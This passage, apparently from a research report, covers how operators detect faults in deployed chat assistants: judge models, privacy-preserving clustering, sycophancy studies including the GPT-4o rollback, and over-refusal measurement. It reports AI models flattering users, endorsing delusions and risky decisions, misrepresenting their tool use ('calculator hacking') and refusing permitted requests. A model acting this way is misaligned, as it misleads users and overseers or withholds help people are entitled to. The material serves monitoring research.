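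The judge model found another of the seven cases by a similar accident. A user asked ChatGPT to rewrite a message begging someone for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. ChatGPT had earlier cautioned against asking for money, but it produced a polished version. The judge model flagged the conversation because it classified the pleas in the message as signs of the user's distress. Sheahan calls this a fortunate catch, and classes the case as possible misuse by the user and probably not a violation of the Model Spec.

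Harm to third parties is therefore another reason to check for unsafe outputs separately from the user's mood. An operator could also have the judge list everyone a reply might affect before it decides whether there was a fault. Otherwise, the judge may stop at the first explanation of the user's distress and overlook harm to someone else.

### What a twofold increase means

The practical value of a twofold difference depends on how common violations are. Suppose 1% of all conversations contain a violation and sentiment worsens in 10% of conversations. If violations are twice as likely when sentiment worsens, about 1.8% of those conversations contain one, compared with 0.9% of the rest. More than 98% of the conversations selected for worsening sentiment would therefore contain no violation of the Model Spec.

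Selecting conversations with worsening sentiment would still save work. A reader would need to read about 55 of them to find one violation, compared with about 100 conversations chosen at random. But the judge would still have to separate most of the false alarms from the real faults, and the search would miss about 82% of the violations. Estimating how many real faults a detector misses requires also sampling the conversations it skips.

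The 1% and 10% are invented because OpenAI didn't publish the share of conversations with worsening sentiment or the share with violations. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the doubling was from 0.01% to 0.02% or from 5% to 10%. OpenAI was also studying its own product, using its own models as judges and its own document as the standard. The result may still be right, but nobody outside the company can check it.

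Sheahan doesn't explain how OpenAI identified the violations in this comparison. If the judges could see that a user was annoyed, they may have been quicker to find fault with the assistant, which would inflate the ratio. One way to test this is to have a judge assess the same replies with the user's later messages removed. Some of the difference between the two assessments would be legitimate, since in cases like the macro the later messages contain the evidence.

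### Why sentiment is not a training target

Sheahan says that OpenAI uses sentiment only to find conversations worth inspecting, not as a goal for its models to optimise. The dating case illustrates one reason, since a model trained to keep that user happy might have assured them that the girl would reply soon, or offered more effective ways to upset her. Such training would also penalise correct refusals, and training on thumbs ratings could similarly reward flattery.

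It would also make the detector less reliable. If the assistant learned to apologise so well for deleting data that users stopped getting annoyed, the operator would no longer find those conversations by looking for worsening sentiment, even though the data would still be gone.

### Clustering without reading the conversations

A list of thousands of diagnoses is too long to read, and the conversations behind them may contain medical details, company secrets or other people's names. Anthropic built a system called Clio to find patterns in conversations without having people read them. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

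1. A model answers a question about each conversation, such as what task the user wanted help with.
2. Another model converts each answer into numbers, as BERTopic does with reviews.
3. A method called k-means sorts the answers into groups. It repeatedly assigns each answer to the nearest group centre and then recalculates the centres.
4. A model writes a title and a short summary for each group.
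5. The system arranges the groups into a hierarchy, so that an analyst can start with a broad category and move to narrower ones.

Clio protects privacy in four steps. The model leaves private information out of its first answers, and the system drops clusters with too few conversations or accounts. The model is again told to omit private information when it summarises a cluster, and a final check removes any cluster that still contains private information. In a test on 19,476 synthetic conversations, Clio assigned 94% to the right broad topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

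Anthropic also used Clio to look for misuse and for errors in its safety classifiers. It found, for example, that the classifiers often flagged requests for help with CVs or for Dungeons & Dragons monster statistics as harmful. For this work, but not for its studies of general usage, Anthropic switched off the minimum cluster size and the final privacy check, and let authorised staff link results to individual accounts. A few of them could also read flagged conversations.

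The minimum cluster size can hide rare harms. If it were 50 conversations, a fault that had destroyed the data of 20 users would never appear as its own cluster. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for detecting rare behaviour, even when the consequences are serious. An operator can deal with this by sending every diagnosis above a certain severity straight to an authorised reviewer, whatever the size of its cluster.

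#### From Clio to Anthropic Insights

Anthropic has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights. In August 2026, the company published the results of a pilot in which teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, designed their own studies of about 250,000 conversations each. One was the study of friction by Shao and colleagues. The researchers received cluster descriptions and counts, but not the conversations themselves.

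The pilot exposed several problems with using clusters to diagnose faults. Anthropic warns that the labels tend to put behaviour in the worst light, partly because the instructions for writing them favour clear descriptions of harm. Agreeing with a user can be labelled "uncritical sycophancy", and a correct answer without caveats can be labelled "overconfidence". Labels also tend to reflect the most worrying conversations in a cluster, so a typical conversation may be much milder.

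Clio's 94% accuracy doesn't apply to this kind of work, because the original tests covered only conversation topics. Anthropic cautions that the tests did not validate judgements about the model's behaviour or the user's emotions. Cluster sizes are also an unreliable measure of how common a fault is, because two runs on the same data produce different clusters, and each conversation can belong to only one cluster even though roughly 10% of Claude conversations cover several topics. Anthropic recommends counting with fixed-category classifiers and using the open-ended clusters to understand what each category contains.

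These errors are hard to notice when nobody can read the conversations. Anthropic removed the answers to one of the Oxford team's questions because it strongly suspected the wording had produced misleading clusters. The teams had tested their questions on WildChat, where they could read the conversations, but some questions that worked there failed on Claude's traffic.

This makes the last step of the pipeline difficult to combine with strict privacy, because someone who sees only a cluster's label can't check whether it is accurate. A reasonable compromise is to let a few authorised people read a small sample of conversations from each cluster, taken only from users who have agreed to this. They should record how many of these conversations show the labelled fault, a different fault or no fault. If only six of 30 sampled conversations in a cluster called "uncritical sycophancy" are clear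 cases, the cluster needs a new label before anyone acts on it.

#### Stronger privacy guarantees

Removing names and dropping small clusters doesn't guarantee privacy. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) showed that private details can leak from such summaries, and that models are unreliable at checking for these leaks. Anthropic had a group at Imperial College London try to identify users from the pilot's published data, and the group didn't succeed in two weeks. Anthropic still plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially, which will hide more of the rare faults.

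Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, built an alternative at Google with a mathematical guarantee called differential privacy. It limits how much any one conversation can affect what the system publishes. Formally, take two collections of conversations, x and x′, that differ by a single conversation. A method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set of possible outputs E,

Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

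For example, if ε is 0.1 and δ is zero, adding one person's conversation raises the probability of any given output by at most about 10.5%. This guarantee holds whatever the language model does, whereas Clio's protections depend on the model following its instructions.

URANIA adds random noise to the size of each cluster and to the counts of keywords in it, and discards clusters whose noisy size is too small. It then writes each summary using only the most common keywords. In the versions that Liu, Cohen and colleagues describe in most detail, these come from a fixed list of about 200. A cluster about lost data might therefore be summarized as "spreadsheets, code, errors". That would be enough to see what people use an assistant for, but probably not to diagnose what it did wrong.

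### Turning a diagnosis into a rate

Once people have confirmed a new kind of fault, an operator can look for it directly instead of waiting for users to react. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. OpenAI adds the fault to a fixed list of categories, writes a grading prompt for it and applies the same prompt to a sample of conversations from each model. The study covered 20 categories and about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

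One of the categories is "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do a calculation while behaving as if it had searched for information. OpenAI measured it in 35.2 of every 100,000 conversations with GPT-5.4. Few users would notice, since the answer may well be correct. A search for unhappy users would therefore probably miss most cases.

These are absolute rates, which the earlier study lacked, but they come from only part of ChatGPT's traffic. Williams and colleagues excluded temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, and users who had opted out of model improvement. The conversation about the Excel macro would have been excluded if the user had attached the spreadsheet.

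Outsiders can't run the graders on ChatGPT's logs, but they can use public conversations instead. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) took about 100,000 WildChat conversations, replaced the last reply in each with one from a newer OpenAI model, and had GPT-5 grade the new replies. The resulting rates of 19 kinds of fault were typically within a factor of about three of the rates in ChatGPT's own traffic. The errors were much larger for faults involving tools or long tasks, which are scarce in WildChat. The method also can't detect faults that only a user's reaction would reveal, because no user saw the new replies.

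Sheahan and Carroll used a similar approach to compare 15 models from four companies, using GPT-5.4 to judge whether each reply contained anything misaligned. They acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. The ranking hardly changed when they used o3 as the judge, but o3 is also an OpenAI model. Repeating the comparison with judges from the other companies would be a better test.

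## Detecting sycophancy when users like it

Most methods that detect faults from user reactions depend on users showing displeasure, but sycophancy often pleases them. When an assistant calls a weak business plan brilliant, the user may thank it, click thumbs-up and return the next day with another plan. A search for worsening sentiment would miss this conversation, and a satisfaction score would count it as a success. An honest reply to the same plan might draw an objection and a thumbs-down. An operator that judged by these reactions alone would conclude that the flattering version of its assistant was better.

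### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI made roughly this mistake with the GPT-4o update that users later exposed by complaining online. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains how the update passed the company's checks.

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals score them on things like correctness, safety and whether users like them, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of response more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought the thumbs data had probably made the problem worse, since users sometimes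 favour agreeable responses. OpenAI doesn't describe any test of the same update without the thumbs signal, so we can't say how much of the sycophancy that signal caused.

Before the launch, offline evaluations (tests on fixed sets of prompts) generally gave good results. The safety evaluations mostly looked for direct harms by malicious users, but flattery hurts other users. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and tracking their thumbs ratings, their preferences between pairs of responses and how much they used ChatGPT. These users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and the hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of the pre-launch evaluations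 measured it.

OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions than to the testers' doubts, a decision it later called wrong. The rollout began on Thursday, April 24 and finished the next day. OpenAI monitored usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt (instructions the model receives with every conversation) to reduce the harm. On Monday, April 28, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first post about the episode.

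The written complaints contained details that ratings couldn't capture. Fortune reported that ChatGPT told a user who claimed to be God, "That's incredibly powerful." Another user, quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, begged ChatGPT to stop after it praised them for saying "something deep as hell".

| | Aggregate ratings | Written complaints |
|---|---|---|
| When OpenAI could see them | Before the launch, from the A/B test | After the launch |
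| What they showed | The users who tried the update seemed to like it | Lavish praise for ordinary remarks, support for delusions, encouragement to stop taking medication |
| What they left unclear | Why users liked it | How many users had received such replies |

Both kinds of evidence could be accurate. A compliment is pleasant once but tiresome after every message. Fortune reported that Kelsey Piper, a writer at Vox, guessed this was a "New Coke phenomenon", referring to the sweeter recipe that did well in taste tests in 1985 and then provoked a public backlash. An average can also hide a rare harm, particularly if the people harmed liked what the assistant told them. OpenAI didn't publish the A/B results or say whether thumbs ratings fell over the weekend, so outsiders can't tell which explanation matters more.

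OpenAI had expected the update to be subtle and hadn't drawn attention to it in advance. The early complaints are therefore somewhat stronger evidence, because no announcement had prompted users to look for a new personality. Later complainers, though, had presumably seen the earlier posts.

### Higher approval for riskier conversations

The GPT-4o episode involved one update at one company. *Who's in Charge?* tested whether users approve of potentially harmful conversations more generally, using data from Claude. The researchers, from Anthropic and two other institutions, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential", which covers three ways that an assistant could undermine a user's judgement:

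- **Reality distortion:** the assistant could lead the user to a false belief, for example by confirming a self-diagnosis without any caveats.
- **Value judgement distortion:** the user hands moral judgements to the assistant, for example by asking whether a partner is toxic and accepting the verdict.
- **Action distortion:** the user hands over important personal decisions, for example by sending a break-up message exactly as the assistant wrote it.

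The study measured potential because a conversation rarely reveals what a person truly values or what they did afterwards. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious intent. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of distortion. Anthropic published these approximate rates:

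| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Severe cases are rare, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential. The risk was concentrated in certain topics. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% on software development. An operator with a limited budget for expensive judges could therefore use them first on conversations about personal advice.

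More than 95% of the ratings were within one level of a human's rating. This is a lenient test on a four-level scale, since a classifier that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe". The first filter also lost slightly over 10% of the conversations with moderate or severe ratings. The rates are therefore rough, and they don't measure sycophancy specifically. Sycophantic validation was the most common mechanism of reality distortion, and outright invention was rare. But action distortion mostly involved the assistant writing complete scripts and making decisions for the user, which doesn't require flattery.

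To measure user approval, the researchers applied the same classifiers to over 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. They compared the thumbs-up rate in flagged conversations with the rate across all rated conversations. They also looked at "actualised" cases, in which the user appeared to have adopted a false belief or acted against their own values.

| Kind of distortion | Approval where the potential was moderate or severe | Approval in actualised cases |
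|---|---|---|
| Reality | Above baseline | Above baseline |
| Value judgement | Above baseline | Below baseline |
| Action | Above baseline | Below baseline |

The middle column shows that users approved of the riskier conversations more than usual, which is a problem for any detector based on ratings. The higher approval held across all topics, so it isn't just that people rate more generously when they discuss their relationships.

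The drop in the last column partly reflects how the classifiers identified cases. They often recognised actualised value and action distortion by the user's expressions of regret, and people who regret following advice will naturally rate it poorly. Reality distortion has no such drop because most of these users still held the distorted belief. Some were still grateful to Claude after they had cancelled subscriptions, ended relationships or sent confrontational messages because of a conspiracy theory it had endorsed.

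The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose during the year, most sharply around June 2025. The researchers couldn't identify the cause. Claude, the users who leave ratings, or the topics they discuss may have changed. The share could also have risen because fewer ratings were about basic mistakes.

The ratings also can't show how the same users would have rated a more candid assistant, because each rating covered a whole conversation and users saw no alternative replies to compare.

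### Experiments on sycophantic advice

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, made this comparison by randomly assigning people to a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic AI. They first tested how often 11 models endorsed users' actions. On average, the models said the poster was not at fault in 51% of 2,000 Reddit posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models also endorsed 47% of a set of potentially harmful actions, including deception and self-harm.

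The 47% is calculated only from replies that explicitly endorsed or rejected the action. A typical model gave such a verdict on only about 1,400 of the 6,560 statements in the set, so an operator that copied the measure should also report how often its assistant takes a position.

The team then ran two experiments. In one, 804 people read about a conflict in which most people would blame the user, followed by an AI response that either supported the user or didn't. In the other, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with an AI for eight rounds. The team had checked that the sycophantic AI endorsed users about as often as commercial models do. Participants answered on scales from 1 to 7, and the table shows how much sycophancy changed their answers on average.

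| Outcome | Reading about a conflict | Discussing their own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that the user was in the right | +2.04 (62% higher) | +1.04 (25% higher) |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.45 (28% lower) | −0.49 (10% lower) |
| Rated quality of the responses | 9% higher | 9% higher |

Participants also trusted the sycophantic AI more and were more willing to use it again. An operator that tracked only quality, trust and return visits would have seen all three improve while its users became less willing to apologise. Some of the harm would fall on the other person in the conflict, who can't rate the AI's responses.

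These results are stronger evidence of cause and effect than the Claude ratings. But the team measured people's intentions straight after the conversation, and some may have apologised the next day anyway. The team also deliberately had people recall ambiguous, fairly minor conflicts to avoid distressing them. The effects could be larger or smaller when someone asks about a more serious problem, such as whether to end a marriage.

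*Science* published the study in March 2026 (Stanford University, 2026). According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), it had 2,400 participants and found that the models affirmed users 49% more often than people did, compared with 50% in the earlier version.

In an exploratory analysis, sycophantic responses were less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider their point of view. A judge model can check the assistant's reply for this without relying on the user's reaction.

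### How users notice sycophancy

Some users do recognise sycophancy, and their methods can help operators. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *AI Sycophancy*, collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from r/ChatGPT, a large Reddit community, posted between July and December 2025. They searched for 73 related terms because many people describe sycophancy without using the word. Users reported several ways of detecting it:

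- **Noticing stock praise.** One user complained that answers to technical questions always opened with a compliment.
- **Proposing something bad on purpose.** A startup founder suggested weak business ideas, and ChatGPT supported them all.
- **Asking another assistant.** Another user gave the same proposal to two assistants. One rejected it and ChatGPT approved it.
- **Rewording the question.** Several users found that any hint of the answer they wanted pushed ChatGPT toward it.
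- **Playing both sides.** A user described someone losing their temper, and ChatGPT criticised that person. The user then claimed to be that person, and ChatGPT praised their composure.
- **Objecting to see what happens.** One user stopped trusting ChatGPT's judgement because it answered "You're correct" to every objection, including mistaken ones.

Apart from stock praise, all of these require a comparison, such as with a second assistant, a different wording or the user's own knowledge. Someone who asks a question once and likes the answer has nothing to compare it with. A judge model that reads only one conversation has the same problem. An operator, however, can put the same question to its assistant in a different form much more easily than most users can.

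We can't tell from the study how many users notice sycophancy, because the researchers searched for people who were already discussing it, in a community of people interested in ChatGPT. They estimated that 9.46% of the discussions expressed serious concern about it and 9.96% expressed positive feelings toward it or related behaviour. These estimates come from word lists, which can easily misclassify a post like "I hate that they took away the old, kind version".

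Some users value the behaviour that others complain about. One credited ChatGPT with saving her life and her children's. She had thought it was just being agreeable, until she learned that her therapist also suspected domestic violence. A mental wellness practitioner defended replies that recognised the courage it takes to seek help.

Noshin and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't try to eliminate sycophancy everywhere. The disagreement is partly about definitions. If sycophancy means sacrificing accuracy or the user's interests, telling a frightened person that it took courage to ask for help isn't sycophantic, because it is kind and probably true. A detector should therefore judge whether the assistant's support was warranted, not just how warm it was. Anthropic reports early results from the Oxford team in which users were more positive in conversations where Claude was warm,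 but we would expect that whether the warmth was justified kindness or flattery.

### Five signals in one conversation

Suppose a user asks an assistant whether to put £30,000, nearly all their savings, into a friend's café. The assistant advises them to see the accounts first. The user answers, "You're being so negative", and the assistant apologises and calls the café an exciting opportunity. When the user says their sister thinks the plan is reckless, the assistant replies that she may lack the user's instinct for business and calls the investment bold and brilliant. The user writes, "Amazing, sending the money tonight", and clicks thumbs-up. Three weeks later, in a new conversation, the user writes, "He won't show me the accounts. I should have listened to my sister."

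In the first conversation, the user objected only to the assistant's best reply. A dissatisfaction detector might flag "You're being so negative", and a careless analyst would conclude that the assistant is too cautious.

Five other signals would help to find the real fault, though each can also cause false alarms.

| Signal | In the café case | Typical false alarm | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
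| The assistant reverses itself after pushback without new evidence | It drops its advice after "You're being so negative" | The first answer was wrong | Ask the original question again in a new conversation |
| Agreement grows over turns | Caution becomes "exciting", then "brilliant" | The user improved the plan | Compare the first and last versions of the plan |
| Opposite claims both win assent | It would also praise a user who had decided not to invest | Both choices are reasonable | Use questions where only one side can be right |
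| The user later reports regret | "I should have listened to my sister" | Good advice had a bad outcome | Judge the advice by what the user had said at the time |
| Praise comes with a risky decision | It calls spending the savings "brilliant" | The decision is risky but sound, such as leaving a violent partner | See whether the reply mentions the main risk |

**Reversal after pushback.** *Who's in Charge?* describes a group of severe cases in which Claude dropped its caution about medical conspiracy theories and pseudoscience after users objected. To find reversals like this, a judge model can quote the assistant's two positions and everything the user wrote between them, then decide whether any of it was a reason to change the answer. A good argument counts as a reason even if it contains no new facts, such as when a user points out an arithmetic error. In the café case, the user offered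 only an accusation, so the judge should flag the reversal.

**Growing agreement.** The judge can rate how strongly each reply endorses the user's plan, from 1 to 5. The café replies might score 2, 4, 4 and 5. In the Claude data, most groups of conversations with reality distortion potential escalated this way. Conversations about value judgements and personal decisions were usually stable, so this signal would miss many of them. An assistant that calls a user's partner a narcissist in its first reply and keeps doing so would score 5 throughout, so the operator should look at the starting score as well as the change.

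**Agreement with both sides.** Users seldom argue both sides, so the operator has to create the second version. A model can rewrite the café question as if the user had decided not to invest and wanted to know if that was right, leaving all the other facts unchanged. The operator then compares the assistant's answers to the two versions. If it sided with the user in both versions of 60 out of 200 questions, the rate would be 30%. This test works even when every user likes the answers. An operator can repeat it for each new version of the assistant, and outsiders can run it using questions they write themselves.

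The judge should decide whether the reply endorses the user's conduct, since agreement with the user's words can be misleading. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a user who writes, "I think I did something wrong". An assistant that answers "No, you did not" disagrees with the statement, but it may still be telling the user what they want to hear.

Later regret is strong evidence that the user was unhappy with the outcome, but it usually comes too late to prevent the harm. The user may also express it in a different conversation, or the operator may never see it. *Who's in Charge?* examined each conversation separately and found actualised action distortion in only 0.018% of them, which the researchers regard as a lower bound. Linking users' conversations would find more cases, including the one about the café, but would somewhat reduce their privacy. The judge also needs to read the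 earlier advice, because a user who writes "I should have listened to you" may mean that the assistant was right.

Some users never express regret because they still believe what the assistant told them. The judge could instead look for signs that these users have acted on a doubtful belief, such as saying "you've opened my eyes" and then mentioning that they have cut off contact with their family.

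**Praise for a risky decision** is a signal that comes early enough to help, since the user may not have acted yet. The judge should consider how much the user could lose, whether they could undo the decision and whether the assistant mentioned the main risk. An assistant can exaggerate its praise for a haircut without doing much harm. A reply that admired the café user's ambition but told them to see the accounts would pass.

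#### Combining the signals

Suppose 200 of 10,000 advice conversations contain serious sycophancy, and the judge reports a reversal without a good reason in half of those 200 and in 5% of the others. The reversal signal would then flag 100 real cases and 490 false ones, a precision of about 17%.

Suppose that praise for a risky decision appears in 60% of the sycophantic conversations and 4% of the others. If the two signals are independent, requiring both would flag 60 real cases and about 20 false ones. Precision would rise to 75%, but recall would fall from 50% to 30%. In practice, precision would probably be lower because the signals probably aren't independent, as both tend to appear in emotional conversations about big decisions. An operator could require two signals for routine reports and only one when the user might lose their health, home or savings.

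The user's circumstances can help reviewers decide which flagged conversations to read first. In the Claude data, disempowerment potential was more common when users were vulnerable, emotionally attached to Claude, dependent on it or inclined to treat it as an authority. These users were also more likely to show signs of having acted on what Claude told them. Any sycophancy is more dangerous when a user says something like "you know better than me", although such a statement isn't itself evidence of sycophancy.

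The judge should rate the assistant's replies before it sees how pleased the user was, and read the user's later messages in a separate step to look for regret. People should also check a sample of the results.

### Training on the feedback used for detection

Training an assistant on user feedback can make that feedback useless for detecting sycophancy. Suppose users give a thumbs-up to 90% of the sycophantic replies they rate and 75% of the candid ones. If 10% of the rated replies are sycophantic, overall approval is 76.5%. If training on those ratings raises the sycophantic share to 40%, the assistant gets worse, but this raises approval, the operator's main measure of quality, to 81%.

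Thumbs-down clicks are more useful than thumbs-up clicks for finding faults because, as OpenAI notes, they usually mean something went wrong. But an operator should not treat a lack of thumbs-down clicks, or a large number of thumbs-up clicks, as evidence that a personal-advice feature is safe.

Developers often train a preference model, which learns to predict which of two responses people would prefer, and use its scores as a reward instead of raw clicks. *Who's in Charge?* tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses. The researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies, generated up to 32 replies to each, and selected the one the preference model scored highest. Choosing from more replies did not substantially change how often the selected reply was disempowering.

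The preference model therefore didn't favour such replies as strongly as the thumbs ratings would suggest, but it didn't discourage them either. The result is tentative because the prompts were artificial and the model that graded the replies sometimes classified them inconsistently for no apparent reason.

Training on complaints can hide faults, as training on sentiment would. An assistant could learn to avoid stock praise but still endorse every plan, and fewer users would notice the sycophancy.

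The same can happen with the five signals. An operator that penalised reversals might get an assistant that agreed with the café user from the start, or one that refused to admit its mistakes. The operator should therefore keep some tests, such as a private set of two-sided questions, out of training and use them only for measurement. If the number of reversals falls but the assistant still sides with whoever is asking, the training has probably just hidden the problem.

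Operators could also ask for ratings later. The café user was delighted on the night of the transfer but would probably have answered differently a month later. A short question such as "Did this advice turn out well?" would capture some of that change, though only from people willing to reply. It would miss many of the users with distorted beliefs, because they would still give a thumbs-up.

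## Detecting over-refusal and unsafe outputs

Suppose one user asks an assistant how much paracetamol an adult can safely take in a day, and another asks how to read his wife's messages without her knowing. The assistant refuses both requests, and both users complain. The first complaint points to an over-refusal, but the second is about a correct refusal. If the assistant had helped the second user, he would probably have thanked it for an unsafe output.

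An operator has to decide whether the assistant should have answered before considering how the user reacted. It can't just count complaints as faults and thanks as successes.

### Refusals and toxic prompts in the public logs

Liu and colleagues checked whether refusals explain much of the negative feedback in LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. From each collection they sampled 1,000 turns that came before negative feedback, 1,000 before positive feedback and 1,000 at random. They grouped the assistant's replies by meaning to find the refusals. Refusals made up about 2.5% of the replies in LMSYS-Chat-1M and under 1% in WildChat. They were no more common before negative feedback than elsewhere, so the team concluded that users mostly object to poor answers.

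This evidence is weaker than it looks. A rate of 2.5% means about 25 refusals in a sample of 1,000, and the WildChat samples had fewer than ten each, so only a large difference would have shown up. The team also used GPT-4o-mini to find the feedback, and in their own test on complete conversations, only about 61% of the turns it flagged contained any, so part of the "negative" sample was probably ordinary conversation. The method also couldn't count users who left straight after a refusal as dissatisfied, because they sent no further message.

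The conversations date from 2023 and early 2024 and are mostly with Vicuna, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the refusal rates are weak evidence of how often assistants in use today refuse.

Liu and colleagues also scored users' messages with Perspective, a tool that rates how toxic a text is. In both collections, prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than random ones. The team read some of these prompts and found that users tended to praise the assistant for not refusing an improper request. But in LMSYS-Chat-1M, prompts that led to negative feedback were also slightly more toxic than random ones. Toxicity scores can also miss dangerous requests, since someone can ask politely for help with a poisoning.

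### Users who leave after a refusal

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, measured whether refusals drive users away. Users who send risky prompts may be more likely to leave regardless of the assistant's reply, so simply comparing refused and answered users would be misleading. Kireyev therefore used the randomness in text generation, which leads the same model to sometimes refuse a prompt and sometimes answer it. For example, two people sent Vicuna-13b an identical request for a violent speech by a gangster. The model refused one of them, who left, and answered the other, who continued the conversation.

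Kireyev compared many such cases and adjusted statistically for the content and riskiness of the rest. The study covered 15 models in LMSYS-Chat-1M and the later WildChat-4.8M, using only English prompts that a moderation tool had rated at least slightly risky. Some models appeared in two samples of conversations, and 13 combinations of model and sample had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven, a refusal reduced the share of users who sent another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect.

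The adjustment made a large difference for some models. Users of Koala-13b, an open model, were 21 points less likely to continue after a refusal, but the adjustment reduced this gap to about 3 points, which could not be distinguished from zero. An operator that blamed the refusal every time a user left after one would greatly overstate the effect of refusals.

Some users kept asking instead of leaving. In one sample of GPT-3.5 conversations, 78% of the non-empty messages that followed a refusal repeated or escalated the request. About 17% used tactics typical of jailbreaks, compared with 5% of those that followed an answer. Many other users sent an empty message, which made the model generate another reply that often contained what it had just refused to write. A detector that treats every repeated request as a sign of a bad reply would count these refusals as over-refusals.

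Departures can't show whether a refusal was correct, because Kireyev didn't separate allowed requests from forbidden ones. The newest model in the main results, GPT-4.1-mini from 2025, showed almost no effect. Kireyev also warns that many users of these sites are enthusiasts and testers, so the figures shouldn't be applied to consumer products.

### Do people accept refusals that are justified?

The evidence suggests that people dislike most refusals, though they tolerate some more than others, so their reactions are an unreliable way for operators to identify unjustified refusals.

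In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, Pasch (2025) analysed nearly 50,000 pairs of replies that Chatbot Arena users had compared. He trained a classifier on 3,500 hand-labelled replies to separate ethical refusals, which cite safety or morality, from technical ones, such as "I cannot access real-time data".

| Type of reply | Share of all comparisons won | Share won against a normal reply |
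|---|---|---|
| Normal | 36% | – |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 4% |

The penalty for refusing was smaller when the prompt was clearly sensitive, for instance when it involved something illegal, and when the refusal was detailed and specific to the request. So users' reactions give some information about whether a refusal was justified. But people in the Arena saw another model's answer beside the refusal, which probably made the refusal look worse than it would in an ordinary chat.

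*Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), an experiment on how people perceive refusals, found that how the assistant responded affected users' opinions far more than what they were trying to do. People rated flat refusals worst and were least negative about replies that gave part of what they wanted. A polite partial answer to a dangerous request could therefore draw fewer complaints than a blunt refusal, even if the answer was unsafe.

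People can prefer a false answer to none. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, had 599 people rate a series of 18 replies to factual questions. Participants were most satisfied with correct answers, then with invented ones, and least satisfied with refusals, although they rated invented answers less accurate than correct ones. Explaining a refusal raised satisfaction only when refusals were rare. The refusals were due to missing or conflicting information, so the results may not apply to safety refusals. Still, they show that an operator that ranked replies by satisfaction could favour an invented answer about a medicine over an honest "I can't answer that".

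### A procedure for refusals

An operator can avoid relying on users' approval by working in this order:

1. Detect the refusal.
2. Judge the request against the assistant's written rules.
3. Read the user's reaction.

Searching for "I can't help with that" would miss many refusals. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) also counts refusals that appear as warning flags or error codes. Other refusals look like answers. If someone asks for a maximum dose and gets two paragraphs on why they should talk to a pharmacist, the assistant has withheld the answer without saying so.

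A judge model can detect over-refusals and unsafe outputs if its instructions are precise. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) sorts replies into full compliance, partial compliance and noncompliance, based on whether they provide what the user asked for, not on whether they are helpful in general. The team chose its judge by comparing two models on 100 human-labelled exchanges. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) uses a scale from 1, a direct answer, to 5, a reply that refuses even safe related requests, scolds the user or ends the conversation. This scale measures how the assistant refuses, so a high score doesn't prove that it should have answered.

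The judge may be unable to process risky conversations. OpenAI's content filter rejected some of the material Kireyev sent to GPT-5.4-mini for labelling, so he used a second model, WildGuard, to label that material. Without a second model, an operator could miss the conversations it most needs to check. The two models disagreed on 11% of the replies that both labelled, so people should also read a sample.

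The operator should measure refusals in the product people use. Lipphardt and colleagues (2026) found that the web versions of major models consistently applied stricter moderation than their APIs, so tests run through an API would miss some over-refusals.

To check whether a refusal was justified, a judge model should read the request, the conversation before it and the relevant rules, but not the assistant's reply or the user's reaction. It should decide whether the rules allow the request, forbid it or leave the matter unclear, and quote the rule it used. Asking the judge whether the refusal was a good reply is riskier, because models are biased towards some kinds of reply. *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (Pasch, 2025) found that judge models rated ethical refusals significantly more favourably than people did, but found no such gap for technical refusals.

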